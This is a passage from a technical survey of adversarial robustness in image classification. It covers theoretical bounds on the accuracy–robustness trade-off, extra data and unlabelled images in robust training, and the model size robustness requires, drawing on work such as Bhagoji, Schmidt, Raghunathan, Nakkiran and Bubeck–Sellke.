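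A learner also can't build the classifier in the proof, because it sees only training images, not the supports. Replacing each support with that class's training images gives a nearest-neighbour classifier, and pixel distance is a poor guide to what a photograph shows. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different label was 0.479 with the real labels and 0.476 with random ones. If images of the same class were much closer to each other than to other images, random labels would have reduced this distance noticeably.

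Yang and colleagues showed that ordinary networks can represent a suitable function on a fixed set of images. A network they trained on the CIFAR-10 test images reached 99.99% robust accuracy on those same images. This rules out one obstacle, but because the network had memorised the answers, the result doesn't show that it would be robust on new photographs.

Some evidence also suggests that the true separation is smaller than the measured one. In Tramèr and colleagues' study, people gave new labels to some MNIST digits that had been changed by at most 0.3, well below the measured separation of 0.737. If somebody could have written those digits, then the classes come within 0.3 of each other and the data set lacks the examples that would show it. Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked CIFAR-10 images that no longer fitted their labels, which also suggests a smaller separation. But attacked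 images are not natural ones, so neither result settles how close natural classes come.

### From distances to a minimum error

The smallest distance between classes is a crude summary, since a single pair of identical inputs with different labels can bring it to zero. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, instead calculated the lowest robust error any classifier could achieve. If two inputs from different classes are at most 2ε apart, the adversary can move both to their midpoint, so any classifier gets at least one wrong.

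Now pair off as many inputs as possible in this way. If the two classes are equally common and m is the largest share of each class that can find a partner, then

$$\text{lowest possible robust error}=\frac{m}{2}$$

Bhagoji and colleagues proved that a classifier achieving this figure always exists. In the striped task every input has a partner, so m is 1, which gives the 50% found earlier. Finding the best pairing is an optimal transport problem, in which one distribution is moved onto another with the smallest total penalty. Here the penalty is 0 for a move within 2ε and 1 for a longer move.

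The formula also limits how much clean accuracy the most robust classifier can lose. A classifier's clean error is never higher than its robust error, so the loss is at most m/2. There is no trade-off when m is zero, but a large m does not guarantee one, as the equally common Gaussian classes showed.

The researchers applied the formula to 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). Under the ℓ∞ norm, the classes were so well separated that the bound was of little interest. Under the ℓ2 norm, it became informative at larger budgets. Forcing the error up to 50% took a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, so the CIFAR-10 classes are further apart by this measure. In practice, CIFAR-10 was harder: adversarial training stopped converging beyond a budget of 1.5, compared with 3.8 on MNIST. Training on CIFAR-10 is therefore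 apparently not limited by too little pixel distance between the sampled images.

A bound of zero computed from a sample has the same weakness as the separation test. On average, the lowest error on a sample is below the lowest error on the full distribution, because a classifier can fit chance patterns in the sample. For the 60,000 inputs from Tsipras and colleagues' task, the calculation would give a minimum robust error of 0%, but the true minimum is 5%. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also uses optimal transport, but derives some of its bounds from the shape of the class distributions in high dimensions.

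### The argument from high dimensions

Several researchers have used that geometry to argue that robust classifiers are impossible for many kinds of data. They start from concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, any region that holds half of the probability is very close to almost every other point.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, give a simple version for data on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. Take any region covering at least half of the surface, and widen it by ε. The share of the surface that it still misses is at most

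$$\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}$$

With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.1, this is about one part in 7 million.

If any classifier assigns a class at most half of the sphere, other labels cover at least half, so nearly every point is within ε of a label that is wrong for that class. A member of the class is safe only if it lies in the tiny remaining share of the sphere. If the class's probability density is never more than V times the uniform density, the chance of being safe is at most V times that share, so almost every input from the class is vulnerable.

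Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube instead of on a sphere. For an ℓ2 budget, Shafahi and colleagues proved that the chance of being safe is at most

$$U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

where U is the highest density of the class, and uniform data have U = 1. At a budget of 1 the factor multiplying U is only 0.0003. The bound has the same form for an ℓ∞ budget, but there it is much weaker. At 8/255 it comes to about 5 even for uniform data, and a limit of 5 on a probability tells us nothing. A tighter version helps when the classifier assigns a class only a small part of the cube. The researchers also found sets that nearly match the simple bound, so a better proof would not remove most of the weakness.

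*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves a more general result about any classifier that makes some errors on clean inputs. Suppose the inputs have 3,072 independent Gaussian features with variance 1, and the classifier misclassifies 1% of the inputs. Then at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of the region where it errs, and at least 99% lie within 4.65, whatever the region's shape. These distances are small compared with the length of a typical input, which is about 55.

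This limits robustness, but it isn't a trade-off with accuracy. Mahloujifar and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the classifier mislabels the changed input according to that input's own true label, so a perfect classifier cannot be attacked successfully and a more accurate one is harder to attack. Reducing clean error from 1% to 0.01% raises the distance needed to attack half of all inputs successfully from 2.33 to 3.72.

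Dohmatob's *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) similarly concludes that, for a wide set of distributions, no classifier withstands even changes about as large as the task's natural noise. The proof relies on Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality, which holds only for well-behaved distributions. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes an MNIST experiment from this line of work that found the predicted sudden drop in robustness, but notes that MNIST might not satisfy the inequality.

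### Do images fill enough of the space?

The bounds for the sphere and the cube weaken as the data is packed more tightly. If the images in a class use only half the range of each of their 3,072 pixel values, they fit into 1/2^3072 of the cube, and U is at least 10^924. The cube bound then guarantees nothing for ℓ2 budgets below about 18, a third of the cube's diagonal. Real images are surely packed at least this tightly in some form, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

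In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small volume. Suppose the data has n dimensions and is scaled to lie in a ball of radius 1. If a classifier's robust error against perturbations of size ε is at most δ, then at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its probability inside a volume of order e^(−nε). This is because robustly correct inputs must be at least ε inside the region with their label, and moving the boundary of a high-dimensional region inward removes nearly all of its volume. For example, shrinking the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by a tenth leaves about 10^−141 of its volume.

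Tight packing alone is not enough, so Pal and colleagues add a condition on the distance between classes. Each class must have a set that contains all but a share δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Under this condition, there is a classifier with robust error of at most δ + γ. When δ and γ are both zero, the condition amounts to r-separation, so the theorem extends the distance argument to allow some exceptions.

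Their example on the sphere puts one class in a small cap around a fixed point, with a density that grows without limit towards the centre. It spreads the other class evenly over the rest of the sphere. In high dimensions, the second class has almost no probability near the cap, even though the two classes touch, so a flat cut slightly outside the cap is almost perfectly accurate and robust. The sphere bound doesn't contradict this, because the first class's unbounded density makes V infinite.

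Pal and colleagues infer that natural images might be like this, because people classify pictures robustly and some classifiers come with proven guarantees on real data sets. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether images have the geometry that their theorem needs. The number of pixels does not determine how robust a classifier can be. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing every pixel with a square block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness grows in proportion to the ℓ2 size of the image. When they compared enlarged digits of 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 values, the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attributed this at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which fill more of the space of possible images. Weaknesses in training could also explain some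 of the difference.

The high-dimensional theorems therefore leave open whether robust image classification is possible at the usual budgets.

### When classes overlap

Classes can overlap, as when a blurred photograph could show either a cat or a dog. When they do, no r-separation holds and even the Bayes classifier makes mistakes. The theorem of Morris and colleagues covers this case when there are two classes and the classifier can take any shape. It assumes that inputs can occur everywhere, which leaves no gap between the classes, so it never applies to the same data as the separation theorem.

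A one-dimensional example shows how it works. Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of the positive and negative classes, each multiplied by the class's share, with positives mostly on the right. The Bayes threshold t₀ is where p and q are equal. Under attack, a positive input is lost if it lies below t + ε, and a negative one if it lies above t − ε. The most robust threshold therefore satisfies p(t + ε) = q(t − ε), and for small budgets this gives

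$$t_\epsilon-t_0\;\approx\;-\,\epsilon\,\frac{p'(t_0)+q'(t_0)}{p'(t_0)-q'(t_0)}$$

where p′ and q′ are the slopes of the two curves. The threshold moves in proportion to ε as long as the denominator is not close to zero. This is why the theorem requires one density to overtake the other at a steady rate. For equally common Gaussian classes the slopes are equal and opposite, so the numerator is zero and the threshold does not move.

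With more features, the boundary can bend. It moves by at most order ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, but the bound weakens to order √ε if the Bayes boundary has corners, because rounding off a corner can reduce robust error. In a two-dimensional example, Morris and colleagues cut a corner back by a distance s. The shorter boundary leaves fewer inputs within the adversary's reach, which reduces robust error by order εs. The cut also mislabels some clean inputs, which adds error of order s³. The reduction and the added error balance when s is of order √ε.

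Earlier work by two of the same researchers gave a limit of order ε^(1/(d+2)) for inputs with d features. With ε = 0.01 and 3,072 features, that expression is about 0.998, while the new limit's √ε is 0.1. This is a large improvement, although both limits leave out constants that depend on the data.

Boundary distance is not the same as clean error. The theorem uses the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any point of one classifier's positive region lies from the other's positive region (measured in both directions). The clean accuracy lost is instead

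$$\int_{\text{inputs the two classifiers label differently}}|p(x)-q(x)|\,dx$$

Moving a boundary a long way through a region with hardly any inputs can leave accuracy almost unchanged. Moving a long boundary a short way can reduce accuracy much more if many inputs lie there and one class is clearly more likely. In the smooth case, though, a shift of order ε raises clean error by only order ε², as in the earlier Gaussian example. In the corner example, the increase is of order ε^(3/2).

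Being close to the Bayes classifier also doesn't guarantee much robustness. The theorem is about the most robust classifier available, which may still fail often under attack if the classes overlap heavily.

The theorem applies to a fixed task as the budget shrinks. In the striped task, the stripes are exactly as wide as the budget, so they narrow as it shrinks, and the budget is never small compared with the task. For photographs, a budget of 8/255 looks small to a person, but whether it is small in the theorem's sense depends on how densely the classes meet near their boundary, and Shafahi and colleagues point out that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images.

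## How much more data does a robust classifier need?

Even when a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, a training sample may be big enough to find an accurate classifier but too small to find one that is also robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* attributes part of the accuracy gap in image classifiers to this kind of failure to generalise. It reports that robust training worked better with dropout, a common method of reducing overfitting by randomly switching off parts of a network during training.

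How many extra examples robustness takes depends mostly on what the learner already knows about the shape of the data.

### One example or a hundred

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two equally common Gaussian classes with d features. An input of class y (+1 or −1) is

$$x = y\,\theta+\sigma g,\qquad \|\theta\|_2\approx\sqrt d$$

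where g is random noise with variance 1 in every feature. The learner knows everything except θ, the list of d numbers that gives the centre of the positive class. A simple method is to multiply each training input by its label and take the average. With n examples this gives the weights

$$w=\theta+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,g'$$

where g′ is again noise with variance 1. The classifier then labels a new input by the sign of w·x.

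When σ is large, a classifier trained on a single example has weights that are mostly noise, but it can still be accurate. The score w·x averages about d on the correct side and varies by only about σ²√d, because errors in the many weights mostly cancel. The score is therefore reliable as long as σ² is a modest fraction of √d.

An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of ε stops the errors from cancelling by pushing every feature against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With one example that sum is about 0.8σd, so the attack overwhelms the score once ε exceeds about 1.25/σ. To withstand a fixed budget, the learner has to average enough examples to reduce the noise in each weight to about the size of the true weight. That takes around σ² examples, and since σ² can be nearly as large as √d, the number grows with the square root of the dimension.

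Suppose there are a million features, σ is 20, ε is 0.5, and the entries of θ come from a Gaussian with variance 1. The averaging method then gives:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 0% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 0% |
| 75 | over 99.9% | 47% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99% |

Schmidt and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every learning method, not just averaging. With only a few examples, the best estimate of θ is close to zero in every entry. If all the entries are smaller than ε, the adversary can subtract the whole estimate from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. Given the training examples, the two classes then have identical distributions, so no classifier can do better than chance.

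In the example above, the largest entry of the estimate is about 0.43 after three training inputs. This is below the budget of 0.5, so no method can do noticeably better than 50% robust accuracy when averaged over the possible values of θ. With about five or more inputs, the theorem no longer limits robust accuracy in this example, so the best method might need far fewer than 100. In general, the required number of inputs lies between ε²√d/log d and ε²√d, up to constant factors.

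This limit can disappear when the data have a different form. In a second model, every feature is either +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more often than not. One training example is again enough for clean accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example for both. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of images it needed for robust training. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

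The 2018 CIFAR-10 results suggest a shortage of data. An adversarially trained network withstood attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of the test images. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%. On a house-number dataset with more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew.

### What separation saves

Gaussian classes overlap, but *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) shows that robustness can require more data even when the classes are separated. The paper considers classes that a flat boundary can separate with every input at least r away from it, so a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. If the gap between the classes is not tiny compared with the spread of the data, a standard method that puts the boundary in the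 middle of the gap has a clean error of order 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, regardless of the number of features d. But every learning method has a robust error of at least order d/n on some distribution of this kind.

The difficulty comes when the gap between the classes is barely wide enough for the budget. Any boundary inside the gap is accurate, but only one is robust, and the learner has to see examples near the edges of both classes to find it. The number of such examples it needs grows with the dimension.

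Spare room removes the problem. If the gap leaves an extra margin γ beyond r, then a simple algorithm that corrects its boundary after each successful attack has a robust error of order

$$\frac{D^2}{\gamma^2 n}$$

where D is the diameter of the data. The dimension no longer appears, except through its effect on D and γ.

The theorem requires a flat boundary between the classes with room on both sides. CIFAR-10's measured r is more than three times the usual budget, but this doesn't show that the dataset meets that requirement, because r is a distance between pairs of images, and well-separated pairs don't guarantee that any flat boundary divides the classes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extended the favourable result to some curved boundaries, again provided there is room to spare.

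### How correct data can raise clean error

These results explain why robust accuracy lags behind clean accuracy, but not why robust training should make clean accuracy worse. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives an explanation that requires neither overlapping classes nor wrong labels. In its setting, the true function is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but training on correctly labelled perturbed inputs can still raise clean error.

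Their example has three features and a true value that is a weighted sum of them, with weights (4, 0, 4), so the second feature is irrelevant. The learner has one training input, (0, 0, 1), with the value 4. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, (0, 0, 4).

We now add a second input, (1, 1, 0). Its true value is also 4, so it can represent a perturbation that leaves the right answer unchanged. The smallest weights that fit both inputs are (2, 2, 4). These weights split the credit equally between the first two features, although all of it belongs to the first.

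Whether this helps depends on how much each feature varies in new inputs. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the first has variance 1 and the second variance 9. The original weights miss the true value by 4x₁, which gives an average squared error of 16. The new weights miss it by 2x₁ − 2x₂, which gives 4 + 36 = 40. If both features had variance 1, the new weights' average squared error would be 8, and the extra input would have helped.

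So the damage comes from the rule for choosing among the weights that fit. Keeping all the weights small treats the features alike, even though errors on the second feature count nine times as much. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that correct extra inputs cannot raise clean error if all features are uncorrelated and vary equally, or if the training data determine every weight. In the example, one more input that is not a combination of the first two would determine the true weights exactly, so enough data removes this trade-off.

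They found the same effect when fitting a smooth curve to a staircase. With few training points, a straight line follows the staircase fairly well. Forcing the curve to be flat around each point matches the staircase there, but it also bends the curve, which ends up far from the staircase where data are scarce.

On CIFAR-10, the clean-accuracy gap between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the labelled training set grew. The researchers suggest that the gap could vanish with unlimited data, though it might also level off above zero. Tsipras and colleagues had seen the opposite trend, with the loss of clean accuracy appearing only as they added data. Later theory shows that both trends are possible.

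### What unlabelled images add

The learner in the example lacked information about how much each feature varies, which unlabelled inputs can provide. Robust self-training trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled data, uses it to label a large collection of unlabelled inputs, and then trains a robust classifier on both sets. The ordinary classifier's labels are sometimes wrong, but they help keep the robust classifier's predictions close to the ordinary classifier's on common inputs.

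For the linear problem, Raghunathan and colleagues analysed a version that keeps only weights that fit the training data and give the same answer before and after every allowed perturbation. Among those, it picks the weights whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary learner's. If every input in the example can move in the same direction as the training input did, the result is:

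| Training method | Weights | Clean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0, 4) | 16 |
| With the perturbed input | (2, 2, 4) | 40 |
| Robust self-training | (3.6, 0.4, 4) | 1.6 |

They proved that this method's clean error is never higher than the ordinary learner's, and that its robust error equals its clean error. The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear and noiseless, that unlabelled data is unlimited, and that perturbations never change the true value. None of these assumptions holds exactly for photographs.

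Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, gave a more general reason why labels matter less for robustness. They split robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, much as TRADES does. Unlabelled inputs can train the stability part, because checking whether a classifier's answer changes under attack does not require knowing the right answer. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that adding unlabelled CIFAR-10 images to 4,000 labelled ones improved robust accuracy by 21.7%, over 95% of the improvement from adding the same number of labelled images.

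*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already tested robust self-training on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled photographs from a large web collection, mainly to raise robust accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues used the same photographs and measured clean accuracy as well. At a budget of 8/255 they reported:

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
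|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with robust self-training | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with robust self-training | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With the extra photographs, both robust methods improved in clean and robust accuracy. Ordinary self-training used the same photographs, so it is the fair comparison for clean accuracy. On that basis, the gap fell from 7.9 points to 4.6 for adversarial training, and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES. Adding ten times as many images as were in the labelled training set therefore removed about 40% of the loss, which is good evidence that a shortage of data caused part of it. The rest could come from any of the other causes, or from still having too few images. The robust accuracies were measured with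 a single 20-step attack and are probably too high.

A method that uses only the stability part did worse. It reached 56.5% robust accuracy with the same photographs, but its clean accuracy was 83.2%, below that of plain adversarial training. The labels from the ordinary classifier seem to protect clean accuracy.

Robustness didn't always lower clean accuracy to begin with. When the adversary could rotate and shift the images instead of changing pixel values, robust training slightly raised clean accuracy, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

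Images from a generative model could in principle replace the unlabelled photographs, since the method uses them mainly to learn how inputs vary. Generated images would help only to the extent that they vary as real images do.

### When more data widens the gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that extra data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models before narrowing it. This can happen with just one feature, for example when the class means are ±1, the standard deviation is 2 and the budget is 0.5. Training in this example maximises the average score on the correct side, with a cap on the size of the weight.

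Ordinary training multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results, and gives the feature the largest allowed weight with the sign of that average. Robust training does so only if the average is more than 0.5 from zero. Otherwise it gives the feature no weight, because the adversary could cancel whatever the feature seems to contribute. The expected clean scores, as a share of the best possible, are:

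| Training examples | Ordinary | Robust | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 37% | 1 point |
| 16 | 95% | 84% | 11 points |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 1 point |

At first neither learner performs well. The ordinary learner then improves faster, because it needs only enough data to determine the sign of the average, while the robust learner needs enough to establish that the average exceeds the budget. Tsipras and colleagues may have observed the stage where the gap between them grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues the stage where it shrinks, though their experiments also differ in other ways.

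If the budget is larger than the class mean, the gap never closes. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, showed that clean accuracy can then fall steadily as data accumulate. One of their models has N columns, each with a positive point slightly above a line and a negative point slightly below it. The classifier is a step function that starts on the line, where it labels every point correctly. The budget is more than twice the distance from a point to the line.

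When the learner sees a point, robust training moves the boundary in that column far enough to protect it. That puts the column's other point on the wrong side. Seeing both points does not help, because no boundary can protect both. Every column that appears in the training data therefore ends up half wrong, and the clean error after n examples is

$$\frac12\left[1-\left(1-\frac1N\right)^{n}\right]$$

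With 100 columns, this loss is about 5% after 10 examples, 32% after 100 and 50% after 1,000. The task makes the loss unavoidable, and the learner does well at first only because it has not yet seen examples that reveal the conflict.

Min and colleagues also report that, for budgets just below the class mean, clean loss falls, rises and then falls again as the sample grows. Their proof for Gaussian classes is flawed because it uses a formula that reverses a feature's weight in cases where the stated training objective would set it to zero, and with a zero weight the temporary rise disappears. However, the rise did appear in their simulations that count misclassified inputs, for budgets between 0.7 and 1 with class means at ±1. A gap that is growing at one sample size is therefore weak evidence that the task forces a trade-off.

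### A guarantee for data of unknown shape

Most of these results assume a simple form for the data or the classifier. The theorem by Morris and colleagues on the distance between robust classifiers and the Bayes classifier also has a version for finite samples, and it assumes much less. Besides the conditions of the original theorem, it requires only that both classes can occur everywhere in a bounded region. For more than two features, the theorem guarantees a distance of order √ε, with high probability, if

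$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{1/d}<c\,\epsilon^{3/2}$$

for some constant c. Leaving out the constant and the logarithm, that means about ε^(−3d/2) examples. The stronger guarantee for smooth boundaries takes slightly more than ε^(−2d).

These numbers grow exponentially with the dimension. At a budget of 8/255, the weaker guarantee requires about 6 million examples with 3 features and about 4 × 10²² with 10. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which raises the requirement to about 10^6928 examples, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The proof requires the sample to include a point in every small ball in the region, even balls much smaller than the budget. Morris and colleagues think one example in every ball of radius ε should be roughly enough, but CIFAR-10 images would still require more than 10^4600 examples.

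The theorem therefore offers no usable guarantee for photographs. It shows that this much data is enough under its assumptions, but nobody has shown that robust image classifiers need that much. The theorem controls the boundary throughout the region, even where no photograph would ever fall, while accuracy on photographs depends only on the places where they occur. Real images also violate its assumption that both classes can occur everywhere.

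The contrast with the Gaussian model shows how much prior knowledge helps. In that model, the learner knew everything about the form of the classes except their centres, and the number of examples it needed grew with √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Image networks start with an intermediate amount of knowledge. Their design reflects, for instance, that an object can appear anywhere in the frame, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest that building in more knowledge of images could reduce the data that robustness requires.

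## Must a robust model be larger or harder to find?

Even with plenty of data, robustness may reduce accuracy, either because the developer's classifiers are too simple to be both robust and accurate or because no practical algorithm can find one that is both. Researchers have constructed tasks that demonstrate each problem.

### Simple classifiers that have to choose

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, gave an example in which the label y is +1 or −1, and each of n features independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The sign of the features' sum predicts y very accurately when n is large. But with 22,500 features, the sum averages only 450 in the correct direction, and an adversary who can change each feature by up to 0.5 (an ℓ∞ constraint) can shift the sum by 11,250 in the wrong direction.

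Using fewer features makes the classifier less fragile but also less accurate:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 feature | 51% | 51% |
| Sum of 3 features | 51.5% | 13% |
| Sum of 101 features | 58% | under 0.001% |
| Sum of 22,500 features | 99.9% | practically 0% |
| Sum of 22,500 features, each first rounded to +1 or −1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The last row shows that the task doesn't force a trade-off, because rounding undoes the attack, as it did in one of Schmidt and colleagues' models. But a linear classifier can't round, because it can only multiply the features by fixed weights and add up the results. Nakkiran proved that no linear classifier can exceed about 89% robust accuracy on this task, regardless of the number of features.

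For classifiers that add up a chosen set of features with equal weights, Nakkiran also proved that

$$\text{robust error}+(\text{clean error})^{\gamma}\;\ge\;1$$

where γ is a positive constant that depends on the budget. Suppose the classifier uses k features. All of them are wrong with probability 0.49^k, so the clean error is at least that large. To withstand the attack, more than three quarters of them must be right, and the probability of that also shrinks exponentially with k. Robust accuracy is therefore at most some power of the clean error. At a budget of 0.5 the proof gives a γ of about 0.16, so a clean error of 1% allows at most 48% robust accuracy. The true figure is close to zero, so the inequality is quite loose. Morris and colleagues restate it for all linear classifiers, but Nakkiran's proof covers only those with equal weights.

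Rounding adds little to a classifier, but in Nakkiran's second example robustness requires an enormous addition. The input is a string of random bits plus one extra number, and the label is the string's entry in a fixed table of random answers. The extra number is 0 for one label and ε for the other, so a classifier that reads only this number is always right on clean inputs. An adversary with budget ε can erase the difference, and then the classifier needs the table. With 100 bits the table has about 10^30 entries, and a much smaller program can't do noticeably better than guessing. Nakkiran concedes that such a task is unlikely to occur in nature, but suggests that a natural task might be hard in the same way for networks of the size now in use.

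### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, estimated how many parameters a model needs for much more general data. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a model's output changes as its input moves. The model has p parameters, and it learns from n inputs with d features each, scaled to have a length of about 1. The labels are numbers that include random noise with variance σ². If the model's average squared error on the training data is below σ² by some margin α, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

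$$\text{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\alpha}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Fitting n labels takes about n parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. But a model with n parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √d, where d is the input dimension. Keeping that constant fixed as d grows takes about nd parameters, d times as many.

The law has three main assumptions:

- **Isoperimetry.** Any function with a small Lipschitz constant gives nearly the same output on almost all inputs. This holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and the law also allows mixtures of such distributions.
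- **Noise.** The inputs do not completely determine the labels. Otherwise the family of models might contain a smooth function that is always right.
- **Bounded parameters.** No parameter is extremely large, and a small change to one has a limited effect on the output. Without this, a single huge number could encode a list of all smooth functions.

To see why the law holds, suppose the labels are random coin flips of +1 or −1, and fix one function with Lipschitz constant L before looking at the data. By isoperimetry its output is nearly constant, so at least one of the two values has a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²). About half of the training labels have that value, so the chance that the function fits all the labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.

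A family with p bounded parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions. The chance that at least one of them fits is therefore at most e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the law. The bound comes from counting functions, regardless of how they were found, so training a small network to imitate a large one does not get around the law unless the large network is exponentially big.

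The factor of d depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives the resulting bound for arbitrary bounded inputs as √(n/p), without the d. Peter's own theorems keep the d under somewhat weaker conditions, such as inputs that depend on one another in sequence.

### A count for handwritten digits

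MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. That is probably too high, because the images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives between 0.9 and 9 million parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke compared this with the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The 3 million figure is in the predicted range, but the jump came below it, at a size about as close to the 60,000 parameters needed for fitting alone as to the bottom of the range. The comparison is weak evidence for the law, and Bubeck and Sellke call it highly speculative. In 2021 they used similar reasoning to estimate that a good robust model for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs,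 would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust networks for ImageNet had at most about a billion at the time.

### Why smoothness is not test accuracy

The law concerns the fit to training data, and a smooth model that fits its training data can still be useless on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke give an example that needs only about nd parameters. The model puts a small bump around each training input, with a height equal to that input's label, and outputs zero everywhere else. It is smooth and fits every label, but in high dimensions a new input is usually too far from every training input to land on a bump, so the model outputs zero.

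A large Lipschitz constant doesn't prove that a model is easy to attack, because it measures the steepest slope anywhere, including places where no input falls. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small.

The law also applies only to models that fit the noise in their training labels. It does not apply if a developer stops training once the error reaches the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke cite earlier experiments in which stopping early helped robust networks.

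Newer work replaces the steepest slope with a measure closer to robust accuracy, the average distance to the decision boundary. As Peter describes it, von Berg and colleagues (2026) proved that for a classifier that fits n training labels, this distance is at most of order p/(n√d), where p is the logarithm of the number of available classifiers and stands in for the parameter count. Keeping the distance fixed therefore requires a p of about n√d instead of nd. Extra parameters also may not help. Peter cites a 2023 result that random-feature models, which train only the last layer of a network, remain non-robust at any size.

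### Networks of exponential size

In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved that about nd parameters are enough for a network to be robustly correct on n well-separated training inputs of dimension d. They also proved that robust accuracy on new inputs can require a number of parameters exponential in d, even when the classes are r-separated and a flat boundary divides them.

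The proof starts with a grid of points on a flat sheet through the middle of a d-dimensional cube, with neighbouring points at least 2r apart. A coin flip determines whether each point moves very slightly above or below the sheet. The side it lands on is its class, so the sheet separates clean inputs perfectly. But an adversary can push each point back onto the sheet, and then only its position in the grid indicates its class. A robust classifier therefore has to store the coin flip for nearly every position.

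If the sides of the cube have length 1 and r is 0.05, the grid has 10 positions along each of d − 1 directions. With 784 features, that makes 10^783 positions. A network with a limited number of parameters can produce only a limited number of different labellings of the grid. By counting them, Li and colleagues showed that for some patterns of coin flips the robust error stays above a fixed constant unless the number of parameters is at least of order

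$$(2r)^{-(d-1)/6}$$

In this example that is about 10^130. The argument applies to any family of models whose ability to fit arbitrary labels grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters.

But a large network would not be enough. If the pattern really comes from coin flips, the learner can learn about a position only by seeing it in the training data, so it would also need exponentially many examples. The task is therefore a poor model of a developer who has enough data and needs only a bigger network.

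Li and colleagues also proved that when classes are known only to be r-separated, even clean accuracy can require an exponentially large network. Much smaller networks classify photographs accurately, so photographs must have useful structure beyond separation. That structure may make robust classification easier too, but these theorems don't show whether it does.

One such structure is low dimension. Suppose all the data lie on a k-dimensional surface inside the d-dimensional space. Li and colleagues proved that the sufficient network size is then exponential in roughly k log d instead of d, for surfaces that are regular enough. They also proved that some pairs of classes on such surfaces require at least order

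$$\left(2r\sqrt{d/k}\right)^{-k/2}$$

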